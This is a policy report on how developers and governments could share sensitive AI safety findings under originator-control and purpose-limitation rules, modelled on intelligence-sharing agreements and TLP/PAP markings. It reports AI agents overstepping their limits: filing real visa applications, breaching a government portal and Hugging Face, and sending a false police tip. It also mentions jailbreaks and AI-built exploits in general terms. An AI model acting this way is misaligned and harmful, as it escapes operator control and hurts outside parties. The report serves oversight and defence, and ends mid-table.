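# Sharing sensitive AI safety findings under use restrictions

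## Safety findings, the parties that hold them, and the fear of misuse

A safety finding is a piece of non-public information about the risks of an AI system. Most come from the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable models and test them before release. Governments produce some too. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models by voluntary agreement with their developers, and the US Commerce Department has a testing centre, CAISI, which became CAISSI in 2026. Intelligence and cybersecurity agencies also have information that developers lack, mainly about who is trying to steal or abuse the models.

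Much of the information in sensitive AI safety findings would help people who do not have it. The party that produced it, the originator, often withholds it because it cannot be sure what a recipient will do with it. Allied intelligence services face the same problem and manage it by attaching use restrictions to what they share. One such restriction, originator control, lets the recipient pass the information on only with the originator's consent. Another, purpose limitation, lets the recipient use it only for agreed purposes. Whether such rules could work for AI depends first on what the findings are, who wants them and what their holders fear.

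### Three kinds of finding

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help someone cause severe harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The developer and any outside body it allowed to run the tests hold the results. The developer can respond by adding safeguards or delaying release, but it cannot secure a hospital's computers. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) therefore proposes an American early-warning system with a central clearing house. The clearing house would take evidence from whoever found the capability and pass noteworthy reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to prepare for it.

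Such a warning stays useful until other people have the same capability. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading closed models by several months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months in October 2026. A developer that warns defenders on the day it releases a model thus gives them about half a year before an attacker can download an equivalent. These measurements cover only cyber capabilities, and the lag in biology may well differ.

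Incidents are harder to define. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025, and defines an incident by its effects, as an event that harmed someone or, in the case of a near miss, could have. Three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, use a different test in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the administration's word for AI). They define a "control incident" as an event in which an AI agent breaks the limits its operator set by taking significant actions that nobody, whether the operator or an attacker, told it to take. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

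*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that the two tests classify differently. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. The filings were a control incident, but by the test of harm they were at most a near miss. A definition that serves both purposes treats an incident as an event in which an AI system caused harm or escaped its intended limits, and a near miss as an event that could have caused harm.

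The developer usually holds the only full record of an incident, because the agent's logs are on the developer's servers. The affected party, other developers who run similar agents, and sometimes a government could act on that record, but they tend to hear about the incident late. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Hoefer reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and that the company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A report loses much of its value to a victim within days, because the victim may need to close a security hole or discard a false lead. It stays useful to other developers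 for as long as they run agents under similar controls.

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit. It may be in an AI system, such as a jailbreak (an input that gets a model past its safeguards), or in ordinary software that an AI system has examined. Whoever finds the flaw holds the finding, but usually only the product's maker can repair it, and every user must then install the repair. Findings also go out of date. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) expect some vulnerabilities found in AI systems today to become irrelevant within months, as models and their deployment change.

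For ordinary software, attackers tend to exploit flaws faster than defenders patch them. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that figure from the security company Rapid7. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports the rating agency's estimate that the median time to patch a flaw that attackers are known to exploit is 87 days. The two companies counted different things, so one cannot simply subtract the week from the 87 days, but the gap is large on any reading.

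AI is making it easier to build an exploit from partial information. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, already public in the source code but not yet shipped to users, into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Attackers may need even less than a fix. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), a programmer describes how his own agents found a flaw after he gave them only a rough idea of what it concerned. If that holds generally, a bare warning that a certain program has a problem gives away much of the finding, and a recipient can leak that much without seeing the details.

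### Who shares with whom

Findings can travel in four directions. Between developers, the main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member firms signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot, and the Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. Some of these companies also deal with each other directly. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI was working on safety issues with Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September 2026.

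Developers' promises to share findings with governments are looser. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to give "trusted actors", including their home governments, details too sensitive to publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, sets out what that could include before a model exists, such as the expected capability level, the computing power, or who will run the tests. The companies' own written commitments are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives half marks to a framework, evidently Google DeepMind's, in which the company "aims" to tell appropriate authorities about a model that poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The mark is low partly because of the words "may" and "aim to".

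A government can in turn tell developers which foreign services are after their models and how those services operate. Governments also share with each other. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that AI was speeding up cyber threats. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reads the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep offensive AI capabilities out of the wrong hands. If that view is right, warning an ally early is more useful than trying to keep the capability secret.

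Experts rate sharing highly, though it matters which direction of sharing they had in mind. A July 2026 ranking by Gekker and colleagues placed "information and incident sharing" second in importance among priorities for AI security and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The researchers drew up a list of candidate projects after five scoping interviews. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then added to the list at a workshop and scored each project from 1 to 5. The researchers converted the scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 and averaged them. To calculate cost-effectiveness, they divided importance by the effort required, as judged by seven further experts, and by one plus the number of existing efforts.

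The second-place entry combines three projects. Government intelligence for AI companies about threats against them scored 46.75 on importance, just behind a national deterrence strategy at 46.89. A new organisation through which industry and government could share incidents came seventh, at 37.89. Protocols for sharing incidents scored 32.50, but they earned the entry its place in the cost-effectiveness list, where they scored 0.59 against 0.08 for the new organisation. Converting the scores also makes the order fragile. With fourteen people scoring, changing one score from a 4 to a 5 raises a project's average by more than six points, which is more than the gap between first place and fifth. Several authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services, but the conflicts they list concern work such as auditing and testing more than sharing. The ranking is decent evidence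 that specialists want governments to tell developers more, but weaker evidence that they want developers to tell each other or their governments more, which is where most of the fears arise.

### What the holders fear

One fear is onward disclosure, in which the recipient passes the finding to someone the originator would not have chosen. This can happen without a leak or a broken promise if the recipient starts answering to different people. In November 2026, officials at CAISSI, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to an office of the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A developer that had already shared a finding with a technical testing centre could be exposed to this kind of change.

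Another fear is that findings will be used for regulation or litigation. A candid incident report sets out what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, and Hoefer observes that this is as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI reported the breach to the European Union's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta note that it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Other companies may conclude that reporting invites trouble, though they could as easily conclude that the trouble comes from reporting too little, since that was the Office's complaint.

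A recipient misuses a finding only when it breaks the restrictions attached to it, so a regulator that acts on a report it received without restrictions has not misused it. A developer that asks for a promise that a finding won't be used for regulatory purposes is asking the public to give something up, and the public may reasonably refuse.

Another fear is that competitors will use the information commercially. They could estimate release dates from training dates and costs from the amount of computing power, so Belfield expects companies to resist publishing either. A rival could also learn from an evaluation report what the next model can do. The final fear is that the recipient, or someone who steals from it, will use the findings for an attack. A body that collected jailbreaks and unpatched flaws from every major developer would be an obvious target, and Gekker and colleagues warn that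 if such a body were compromised, it could increase risk instead of reducing it.

A holder can also lose by sharing with a recipient who follows every restriction. A company with a better way of stopping jailbreaks has a selling point until its competitors have it too. *On closed-door AI safety research* accepts that laboratories should keep some dangerous results out of the public domain but criticizes "unjustified hoarding" of the rest. Use restrictions can't prevent the competitive loss, because it comes from the use the parties agreed on. Something else has to compensate the holder, such as comparable findings from the recipient.

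It is hard to know how often any of these fears stops a developer from sharing, because outsiders do not see the findings that are withheld.

### Sharing, reporting and response

People use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" as if they meant the same thing, and this confusion makes fears of misuse worse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes the three terms.

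| | Timing | Direction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Ongoing | Among many parties, each giving and receiving | Collective learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | After an incident, within a set period | One way, typically from company to authority | Awareness and oversight |
| Incident response | In real time, once someone has identified the incident | Depends on the case | Containment and repair |

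Sharing is normally voluntary and depends on trust, and the Frontier Model Forum holds that its value falls quickly once participants fear "regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage, or legal liability". Reporting is usually required by law. California, for example, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The practical advice is to keep sharing and reporting separate, because companies would tell their competitors less if telling them about a near miss automatically created a duty to report it to a regulator. The Forum would leave near misses largely to voluntary channels, and it lets recipients use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes.

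The distinction is useful, and it also benefits the companies that drew it. In many industries, near misses are the more instructive events, and if reporting them is voluntary, the companies decide which ones anyone else hears about. NIST, NSA and CISA draw the lines less sharply. Their guidance, also voluntary, sets out a single sequence from containing an agent to telling affected parties, the government and the public, and it provides for sharing near misses with the agencies.

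### One developer and three documents

Suppose that a fictional developer, Calder, is ten weeks from releasing a model. Its testers find that the model can do most of the work of a serious cyberattack. In a test on a simulated company network, it breaks in and takes over the accounts it needs, needing human help only near the end. Calder now holds an evaluation report with the tests and scores. It also holds the log of a near miss, in which the model tried to reach a real company's server partway through a test and a firewall rule stopped it. One tester has also written a working jailbreak, a page of text that makes the model attack any target the user names. Calder's staff suspect that the jailbreak works on other companies' models.

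Calder has to decide what to tell a competitor, Wexley, its own government and the government of an ally.

The jailbreak is most useful to Wexley, because only Wexley can repair its models. The evaluation report would help Wexley test for the same capability, but would also show it how good Calder's next product is. Calder's government could use the report to warn power companies and hospitals, but it also employs regulators and prosecutors, who would read the near-miss log for evidence against Calder. Calder probably has no duty to hand over that log, because Fischer and Presta find that no actual breakout has yet clearly met the threshold in the American state laws, and the logged incident was only a near miss.

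The allied government needs the warning just as much, because its hospitals run the same software. But it has no relationship with Calder, so it would most likely get the warning from Calder's own government, if that government felt free to pass the report on.

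## Originator control: who may pass information on

Under originator control, Calder's government may pass the evaluation report to its ally only if Calder agrees. Intelligence services call this the third-party rule when they deal with foreign services. American agencies have traditionally called it the third-agency rule when they deal with each other.

Some definitions include purpose limitation in originator control. In *Surveillance by intelligence services*, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency defines originator control as a ban both on sharing information with a third party and on using it for a new purpose. Treating the two rules separately is clearer, since a recipient can break either one alone. A ministry that prosecutes Calder using Calder's own report breaks purpose limitation without passing anything on. If an official forwards the report to a hospital for the purpose Calder intended,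 but nobody asked Calder, the official has still broken originator control.

### Secrecy, need-to-know and ownership

Governments classify a document according to the damage its disclosure would do, and let only people with the right clearance and a need to know read it. The main American rules are in Executive Order 13526, and the Information Security Oversight Office supervises their application. Under the order, a person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement and they need to know it.

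These conditions let a recipient pass information on without asking the originator. Suppose an FBI analyst has a CIA report, and a colleague at the Treasury has the clearance and needs to read it. Forwarding the report would satisfy every condition, but under originator control the analyst has to ask the CIA first.

An originator can bind only the people who received the information from it, directly or through others. This is narrower than the right of a patent holder, who can stop even someone who came up with the invention independently from using it. If the allied government's own testers find the same capability in Calder's model, originator control does not stop them from telling anyone they like.

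Under a 1961 American-British agreement on the security of classified information, the recipient makes four separate promises: not to release the information to a third government without approval, to protect it about as well as the sender does, to use it only for the purpose given, and to respect any patents, copyrights or trade secrets in it. Privacy International obtained the terms through a lawsuit and published them in *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018).

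### From UKUSA to NATO and the EU

The best-known intelligence alliance began with much more sharing than restriction. The United States and Britain signed the UKUSA agreement on intercepted communications in March 1946. Each side promised to hand over the intelligence it produced "without request and as a matter of routine", as quoted in Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*. The agreement was extended to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010).

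The restrictions mostly concerned outsiders. NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), a draft the two sides had approved that November, barred each side from any dealings with a third party over communications intelligence until the other had agreed. Within the alliance, an American board decided who in the United States could read the material and a British board decided for the British Empire. Either board could approve a Canadian reader, but a reader from anywhere else needed the approval of both.

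Strictly speaking, this was joint control. Britain had no say over which American officials read a British intercept, but it could stop the United States from giving a third country even an American intercept. Joint control is useful when partners work so closely that nobody can tell who originated what. *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (Byman, 2025) quotes a senior British official as saying that readers of this intelligence in London and Washington seldom know which country produced it. Two governments that test an AI model together would have the same difficulty telling which of them produced a given result.

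Two other clauses of the draft would suit AI developers. A side that withheld a method or technique had to tell the other and describe it well enough to convey its significance. Neither side could give the intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially, unless it had notified the other and obtained consent in each case. American and British officials kept both clauses when they revised the text in the mid-1950s, as NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955) shows.

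Larger groups of states adopted the simpler rule. In a 1997 agreement, NATO's members promised not to disclose each other's classified information to non-members without the originator's consent. The EU Council's 2013 security rules extend the requirement to source material. If a Council document draws on information from a member state, officials need that state's written consent before they release the document outside the Union. If they cannot identify the originator, the Council decides instead.

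### The American default

A system of originator control needs a default rule for documents that carry no instructions. For decades, recipients of classified information in the United States had to ask the originator before passing such a document on. Executive Order 13526 reversed this in 2010. An agency may now pass another agency's classified information to any "U.S. entity" that meets the conditions for access, unless the originator has marked the document to require prior approval. *Sharing other-agency classified information* (2014), in the Code of Federal Regulations, explains the change to State Department staff and notes that "U.S. entity" includes cleared state, local and tribal bodies and private companies. Documents from before the order took effect remain under the old rule.

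The change moved the effort from the recipient to the originator. An originator who does nothing used to keep control of the information but now gives it up, at least within the United States. An AI developer used to the old rule could lose control of a finding by sending it in an unmarked email. The order restricts sharing with foreign governments more tightly. An agency may give them another agency's information only with the originator's consent, or where statutes, directives or the President allow it.

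### How ORCON works

An American intelligence agency that wants to control who passes a document on marks it ORCON, short for "originator controlled". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, set the terms in a policy called *Application of Dissemination Controls* (ICPG 710.1). *Application of Dissemination Controls* requires originators to decide case by case and bars them from using the marking on unclassified information or where another marking would do. The document must also fit one of six descriptions. One covers intelligence that would expose a source or method open to countermeasures. Another covers information that a foreign partner shared on condition that it carry the marking. A third covers assessments of cybersecurity risks and vulnerabilities, which come closest to AI safety findings.

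A recipient has more freedom than the name of the marking suggests.

| What the recipient wants to do with an ORCON document | Does it need the originator's consent? |
|---|---|
| Show it to colleagues in the same intelligence agency | No |
| Send it to its headquarters, or to officials who directly support the head of its department | No |
| Post it in a secure online workspace whose terms allow it | No, but participants may not take it outside to anyone not already authorised |
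| Send it to an agency that is not on the distribution list | Yes |
| Use part of it in an analysis for new readers | Yes |
| Take investigative, operational or legal action because of it | Yes, in advance |

The last row is a purpose limitation within a marking about onward sharing. An agency may be allowed to read a report and send it to its own headquarters, but still need the originator's agreement before arresting anyone because of it.

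If a recipient knows of someone else who needs the information, ODNI requires the recipient to ask the originator for permission to share it. The recipient fills in the originator's form, names every proposed new recipient and use, and explains why each new recipient needs the information for its mission. Within three days, the originator must give its decision or justify taking longer, generally no more than seven days. The limit is 24 hours if someone has to act at once, for instance to make an arrest or issue a terrorism alert, or if the request is an urgent one on behalf of the congressional committees that oversee intelligence.

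An originator that refuses must give its reasons in writing. The recipient can appeal, ultimately to the Director of National Intelligence. Recipients also keep records of what they pass on and report the figures every year.

ODNI tells originators to weigh the benefits of providing the information against "the risks associated with denying the request". Read literally, both are reasons to approve the request. ODNI presumably meant the risks of release to count as well, but the wording fits the rest of the policy, which leans towards sharing. Before publishing a document, originators are supposed to work out with likely readers who else should get it, and to print this "pre-approval" at the top in a form that both people and software can read.

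The appeal would be the hardest part to copy, because it relies on both agencies answering to the Director. Two AI companies have no common superior, and neither do two governments. If Calder refused to let its government warn an ally, the government could argue or legislate, but it could not appeal to an authority that both sides already obeyed.

### Tear lines

An author can avoid a slow release process by writing a document so that readers can pass on part of it without permission. The author puts sensitive details, such as how the agency learned something, above a line and a version for a wider group below it. This is called a tear line because a reader could tear off the bottom of the page and hand it over. ODNI requires originators who use ORCON to separate sources and methods from substance with a tear line or a similar method.

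Tear lines work well when the recipient does not need the secret. A port authority told that a ship is carrying weapons can search it without knowing who gave the information. But the recipient gets only some of the information and cannot judge how good the source is. Byman also found that agencies often take a long time to produce tear-line versions when an ally asks for one, which is a good reason to write them at the outset.

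Some AI safety findings are easier than others to split into sensitive and shareable parts. A hospital can learn what kind of attack to prepare for from an evaluation with its test questions, scores and release dates removed. A jailbreak is much harder to split, because the text itself is sensitive and engineers need it to build a defence. Software vulnerabilities may be the hardest, because even the shareable part can be enough to find the flaw. The programmer quoted by Schneier used agents that found one from only a rough idea of what it concerned.

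### Mixed sources and emergencies

Analysts usually draw on more than one report. Suppose an assessment of AI-assisted hacking uses an evaluation from Calder, an incident report from Wexley and an intercept from an allied service. Under ODNI's policy, a product that incorporates ORCON information "in whole or in part" may go only to people already authorised to receive that information, unless the originator approves other recipients. If each of the three originators has set a list of recipients, the assessment can go only to people on all three lists.

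Getting permission for a wider release quickly becomes harder as the number of sources grows. Suppose each originator agrees four times out of five, and they decide independently. An analysis with one source can then be released 80% of the time, but an analysis with five only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The analyst also has to wait for the slowest of the five to reply. This is why the assessments that combine the most evidence are the hardest to share. The analyst can drop a source whose originator refuses, or ask only for permission to use the tear-line versions. Either is usually better than no release, though readers may then see a firm conclusion without the best evidence for it.

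In an emergency, the recipient may know of a danger to someone whom the originator never considered. In the United States, ODNI tells requesters to treat a matter as an emergency under Executive Order 13526 if they need an answer in less than eight hours to counter an imminent threat to life or to defend the country. The head of an agency, or an official the head has designated, may then authorise disclosure to people who would not normally qualify to see the information, even if the originator requires prior approval. The agency must limit both the information disclosed and the number of people who receive it, and must promptly report the disclosure to the originator.

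The 1961 clauses that Privacy International quotes contain no exception for imminent threats to life. A government that urgently wants to warn a third country must get its partner's permission in time, or break its promise and apologise afterwards. Any agreement on AI findings would benefit from an emergency clause, but limiting the clause to "imminent" threats would exclude many warnings. A warning about a capability that attackers are likely to have in six months, for example, would still have to go through the ordinary process.

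The ordinary process may be fast enough for that kind of warning, because a week's delay uses only a small part of the half-year that defenders have before an open-weight model catches up. A week would be far too long for the victim of an incident to wait.

### Calder marks its documents

Calder applies the rule by writing on the evaluation report that the recipient may not pass it on without Calder's consent. It adds a one-page version with no scores, test details or release date, and pre-approves sharing that page with hospitals, power companies and the allied government's cybersecurity agency. Its government can send the page to the ally the same day and ask later for consent to share the full report.

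Calder also has to define the recipient. If it copied ORCON's terms, its government's testing centre could send the report to headquarters and to the officials around the minister without asking. Developers might reasonably worry about that after the White House asked officials at CAISSI to report informally to one of its offices. Calder could instead name only the testing centre and require it to ask before showing the report to anyone else in the department. The centre would probably want an exception for its own lawyers and managers. A narrower definition means the centre has to ask permission more often and can make less use of the report.

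Calder gives Wexley the full jailbreak, but only named engineers may see it. Wexley has to ask Calder before showing it to an outside security contractor. Originator control fits this case well because Wexley can repair its models without showing the text to anyone else, and Calder's main fear is that the text will spread.

The rule protects the near-miss log least. If Calder gives the log to a department that also employs regulators, the department could do the damage Calder fears without passing the log on. A narrow definition of the recipient would help, but Calder would also need a promise about what the department may use the log for.

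### Late warnings

Critics of originator control have long argued that originators refuse too often and too slowly. The 9/11 Commission wrote in its 2004 report that agencies punished employees who shared too much but held nobody responsible for the harm of sharing too little. It wanted to replace "need to know" with "need to share". The 2010 change of default was a step in that direction, at least between American agencies.

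Byman's report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies shows that similar problems persist with allies. He interviewed more than 35 current and former American and foreign officials and experts. Many complained about NOFORN, a marking that bars release to foreign nationals and that American analysts often apply by default. One foreign official had seen information from their own service come back marked NOFORN. Another said that senior Americans regularly issue directives in favour of sharing but that little changes. American guidance calls for an answer to a sharing request within seven working days, but a US official told Byman that the process "can be a day, it can be a month", depending partly on how many agencies have to agree.

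Reforms meant to increase sharing have sometimes added vetoes. After 2001 the United States set up centres where several agencies worked together. Before that, a single agency could let a cleared foreign official read a report. In a joint centre every agency has a say, and the strictest tends to prevail.

Byman's interviews were anonymous, and he says his questions often focused on problems, so the complaints do not show how common the problems are. Most of the people he spoke to also valued the sharing that takes place. NOFORN also differs from ORCON because it bars a whole class of readers in advance, while ORCON only requires a request. Byman acknowledges that nobody can measure what allies would have done with information they never received. Still, officials from several countries, with no obvious reason to coordinate, describe the same incentives that the 9/11 Commission described twenty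 years earlier. An analyst who can lose a career by sharing and loses nothing by refusing will probably keep refusing, whatever the directive says.

The main defence of the originator's veto is that originators would share less without it. They have reason to be careful, given the breaches Byman lists: WikiLeaks' publication of American files in 2010, Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, and President Trump's disclosure of Israeli information about Syria. He adds that cooperation resumed in almost every case, which suggests that partners value what they receive enough to tolerate occasional breaches.

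Originator control can also protect the people the information describes. Privacy International, which generally criticizes the rule, cites the case of Maher Arar. Inaccurate Canadian intelligence about him reached the United States, and American officials detained him for 12 days and sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. A Canadian commission of inquiry found in 2006 that the federal police had shared information about him without the written caveats their own policy required. Caveats might not have saved him, but they would have given the Americans a clear reason to ask Canada before using the information.

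So the better remedies keep the veto but make originators decide faster and put more effort into refusing, as ODNI's deadlines and written refusals do. The Atlantic Council's *A ten-step guide to transforming intelligence sharing with US allies* (2022) summarises proposals by Sean Corbett, a former British intelligence official, and James Danoy, a former American one. These go further. They would make finished American assessments releasable to the Five Eyes by default, each with a template naming the question it answers, the allies who may have it and any caveats. They would also move the risk of a wrong decision from working-level analysts to their leaders. An AI company could easily copy that last idea by having an executive sign a standing list of what its safety staff may share, so that engineers who kept to the list would not have to fear being blamed.

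### Courts and oversight bodies

The other objection is that an originator's veto can keep information from the people who are supposed to supervise the recipient. On a strict reading, a parliament that oversees its country's intelligence service is a third party. The Fundamental Rights Agency found that most parliamentary oversight committees in the EU had no access to classified information from foreign services, and that laws in Spain, France and the United Kingdom, then still a member, explicitly barred such access. Elsewhere the law did not mention international cooperation. Some took this to mean that oversight bodies could see the information, while others thought they could not because of the third-party rule.

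Alasdair Roberts, a scholar of public administration, called the wider problem "ORCON creep" in a 2004 article. As agencies share more with each other and with foreign partners, outside parties control a growing part of every government's files, and the government's own citizens and legislators cannot see those files unless the outside party agrees. In the United States, for example, when someone makes a public records request for a document that contains another agency's classified information, Executive Order 13526 requires the agency that has the document to refer the request to the originator.

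The British courts considered the rule in the case of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had imprisoned and who said that British officials had been complicit in his torture. In August 2008 the High Court ruled in his favour but left seven short paragraphs that drew on American intelligence out of its judgment. When the judges later decided to publish the paragraphs, the Foreign Secretary appealed. He argued that publication would infringe the "control principle", the government's name for originator control, according to the Court of Appeal's summary of its ruling, *The Queen on the application of Binyam Mohamed* (2010). UK Human Rights Blog's *Mutual confidentiality between intelligence services trumped by open justice requirements* (2010) reports that one of the judges, Sir Anthony May, saw the appeal as a choice between open justice and the confidentiality of what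 one intelligence service tells another.

The government lost because an American court had by then disclosed much the same facts, so there was little left to protect, and it published the paragraphs. Common Dreams' *Binyam Mohamed torture evidence must be revealed judges rule* (2010) reproduces the Foreign Secretary's statement, in which he accepted the decision "in the light of disclosures in the US court" and maintained that the judgment upheld the control principle. He had a point, since the judges agreed that the principle was integral to intelligence sharing, but they did not agree that it was absolute. A foreign service reading the judgment would have learned that a British court could publish its information over its objection, but not when a court would do so.

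Parliament resolved much of that uncertainty in the services' favour with the Justice and Security Act 2013. Mohamed had relied on English courts' power to order someone caught up in another party's wrongdoing to disclose information about it. The Act took that power away for information that comes from or concerns an intelligence service. It also extended closed hearings to ordinary civil cases. In a closed hearing, the judge can read and use the secret material, but the public and the person who brought the case cannot see it. A lawyer with security clearance argues for that person.

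A closed hearing in effect treats the judge as part of the recipient. Several organizations have proposed the same approach for oversight in general. The Council of Europe recommended in 2015 that the third-party rule should not restrict oversight bodies, because otherwise a foreign service has a veto over another country's democracy. Privacy International suggests writing an exception into sharing agreements so that oversight bodies in both countries may review whatever the countries share. In a May 2020 judgment on foreign surveillance, Germany's Constitutional Court required the government to arrange with its partners that they no longer regard German oversight bodies as third parties. Germany has since set up an independent council with judicial members to supervise its foreign intelligence service.

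Originators object that every additional reader is another possible leak. Byman reports that foreign services worry in particular about Congress, but also that the executive branch blames Congress for many of its own leaks. A small committee with clearances and a secure reading room is probably no more likely to leak than the agency it supervises. The worry about courts is better founded, because a court may decide that a fair trial requires disclosure, and no agreement between two agencies can prevent that.

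A developer that shares findings with a government should expect the same conflict, and can settle most of it in advance. Calder's marking could name the legislature's oversight committee and the government's auditors as recipients, provided they follow the same restrictions as the testing centre. Calder, or an official with something to hide, would then find it harder to use the marking to keep the report from the people whose job is to check on both of them.

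## Purpose limitation: what information may be used for

A recipient can keep a finding to itself and still violate purpose limitation. Calder gives Wexley the jailbreak so that Wexley can repair its own models. Suppose Wexley's engineers show the text to nobody, but run it against Calder's model every week and use the failure rate to decide which of Calder's customers to approach. They have respected originator control, but Calder never agreed to that use.

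### Purpose clauses in two agreements

The *Agreement on the Protection of Classified Military Information* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan), which Japan and South Korea signed in November 2016, contains a typical purpose clause. The recipient may not use the information "for any other purpose than that for which it was provided" unless the originator approves in writing. The recipient must also return or destroy the information once it is no longer needed for that purpose. The promises surrounding the purpose clause closely follow those in the 1961 American-British agreement.

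The treaty does not require the originator to write down the purpose, so two ministries could later disagree in good faith about what it was. The recipient must report and investigate any loss or "compromise" of the information, but it is unclear whether using the information for the wrong purpose counts as a compromise. The two governments can settle a dispute only through consultation.

Financial intelligence units have a more detailed version. These are the national agencies that analyse banks' reports of suspicious transactions, and they exchange information about named people that can easily end up in a prosecution. Under the Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025), the recipient should use information "only for the purpose for which the information was sought out or provided". The principles also say how the two sides establish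 that purpose:

1. The unit that asks for information gives its reason and, as far as possible, the intended use.
2. The unit that answers specifies the permitted uses and who else may have the information.
3. The recipient asks again before using it for any other administrative, investigative, prosecutorial or judicial purpose.
4. If the sender wants to know how the recipient used the information, the recipient tells it whenever possible.

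If police or other authorities can search the recipient's database directly, the recipient must store foreign information so that those authorities can access it only in ways the sender has agreed to.

The principles restrict the originator too. A unit should let the recipient pass information to the relevant authorities unless one of a few listed exceptions applies, such as the risk of impairing a criminal investigation, and it must explain any refusal. If it does not explicitly refuse, the recipient may assume consent for the authorities it named. The members adopted that rule in 2022, after a project on obstacles to exchange. The principles are binding, and serious breaches can lead to a compliance process, although most clauses use the word "should".

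Calder could copy the exchange of stated purposes almost unchanged, but it would be less comfortable with treating silence as consent. The units are all the same kind of agency and all want to catch money launderers, so the sender would usually welcome a wider use of the information. Calder can't assume it would welcome the wider uses a government department might make of its information.

### Three marking schemes from cybersecurity

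Cybersecurity teams exchange warnings every day, often with people they hardly know, and have no time to negotiate terms for each one, so they put a short label on the message instead. Many use labels from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of such teams.

FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* has four labels, which almost entirely govern who may see information rather than what it may be used for. RED information is for the individual recipients only. Recipients may share AMBER information on a need-to-know basis within their organisation and with its clients, though a stricter variant excludes the clients. GREEN information may go to a wider community, such as security professionals in general, but not onto public channels. CLEAR information may go to anyone. Recipients may share AMBER information only to protect their organisation and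 its clients and to prevent further harm, but this condition doesn't restrict how they use the information themselves.

The Permissible Actions Protocol (PAP) uses the same colours to limit what recipients may do with information. In its *Frequently asked questions*, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI explains how it applies them to its own warnings. Suppose ANSSI circulates the internet address of a server that a group of hackers uses. Under PAP:RED, a recipient may work with the address only on an isolated system set aside for investigations. Under PAP:AMBER, the recipient may search its live systems for the address and set up an alert, but may not block it. PAP:GREEN allows blocking. It makes sense to restrict blocking more tightly than searching, because a blocked connection shows the hackers that someone has found them. A message can carry both a TLP and a PAP label. For example,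 a contractor may receive a warning marked TLP:AMBER and PAP:RED, but may examine it only on the isolated system.

FIRST's Information Exchange Policy (IEP) puts restrictions on who may see information and what they may do with it into a file that software can read. In *Information Exchange Policy 2.0 Framework Definition*, MacDonald, McKitrick and Kaeo (2017) explain that the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) still worked for its original purpose, but providers needed to convey more than who could see the information, partly because it can be commercially sensitive. In *Information Exchange Policy 2.0 JSON Specification*, MacDonald and McKitrick (2019) give each policy thirteen compulsory fields. One contains the TLP colour. Another covers permitted actions, with five levels ranked by how visible the action would be to outsiders. Others cover whether the recipient may warn affected parties, name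 the provider or resell the information unchanged, and when the policy expires.

Calder could mark its jailbreak for Wexley under each scheme.

| Scheme | Calder's marking | What Wexley may do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLP | TLP:RED | Let only the named engineers see the text | What the engineers use it for |
| PAP | PAP:GREEN | Search its systems for the jailbreak and block it | Whether it may also test Calder's model |
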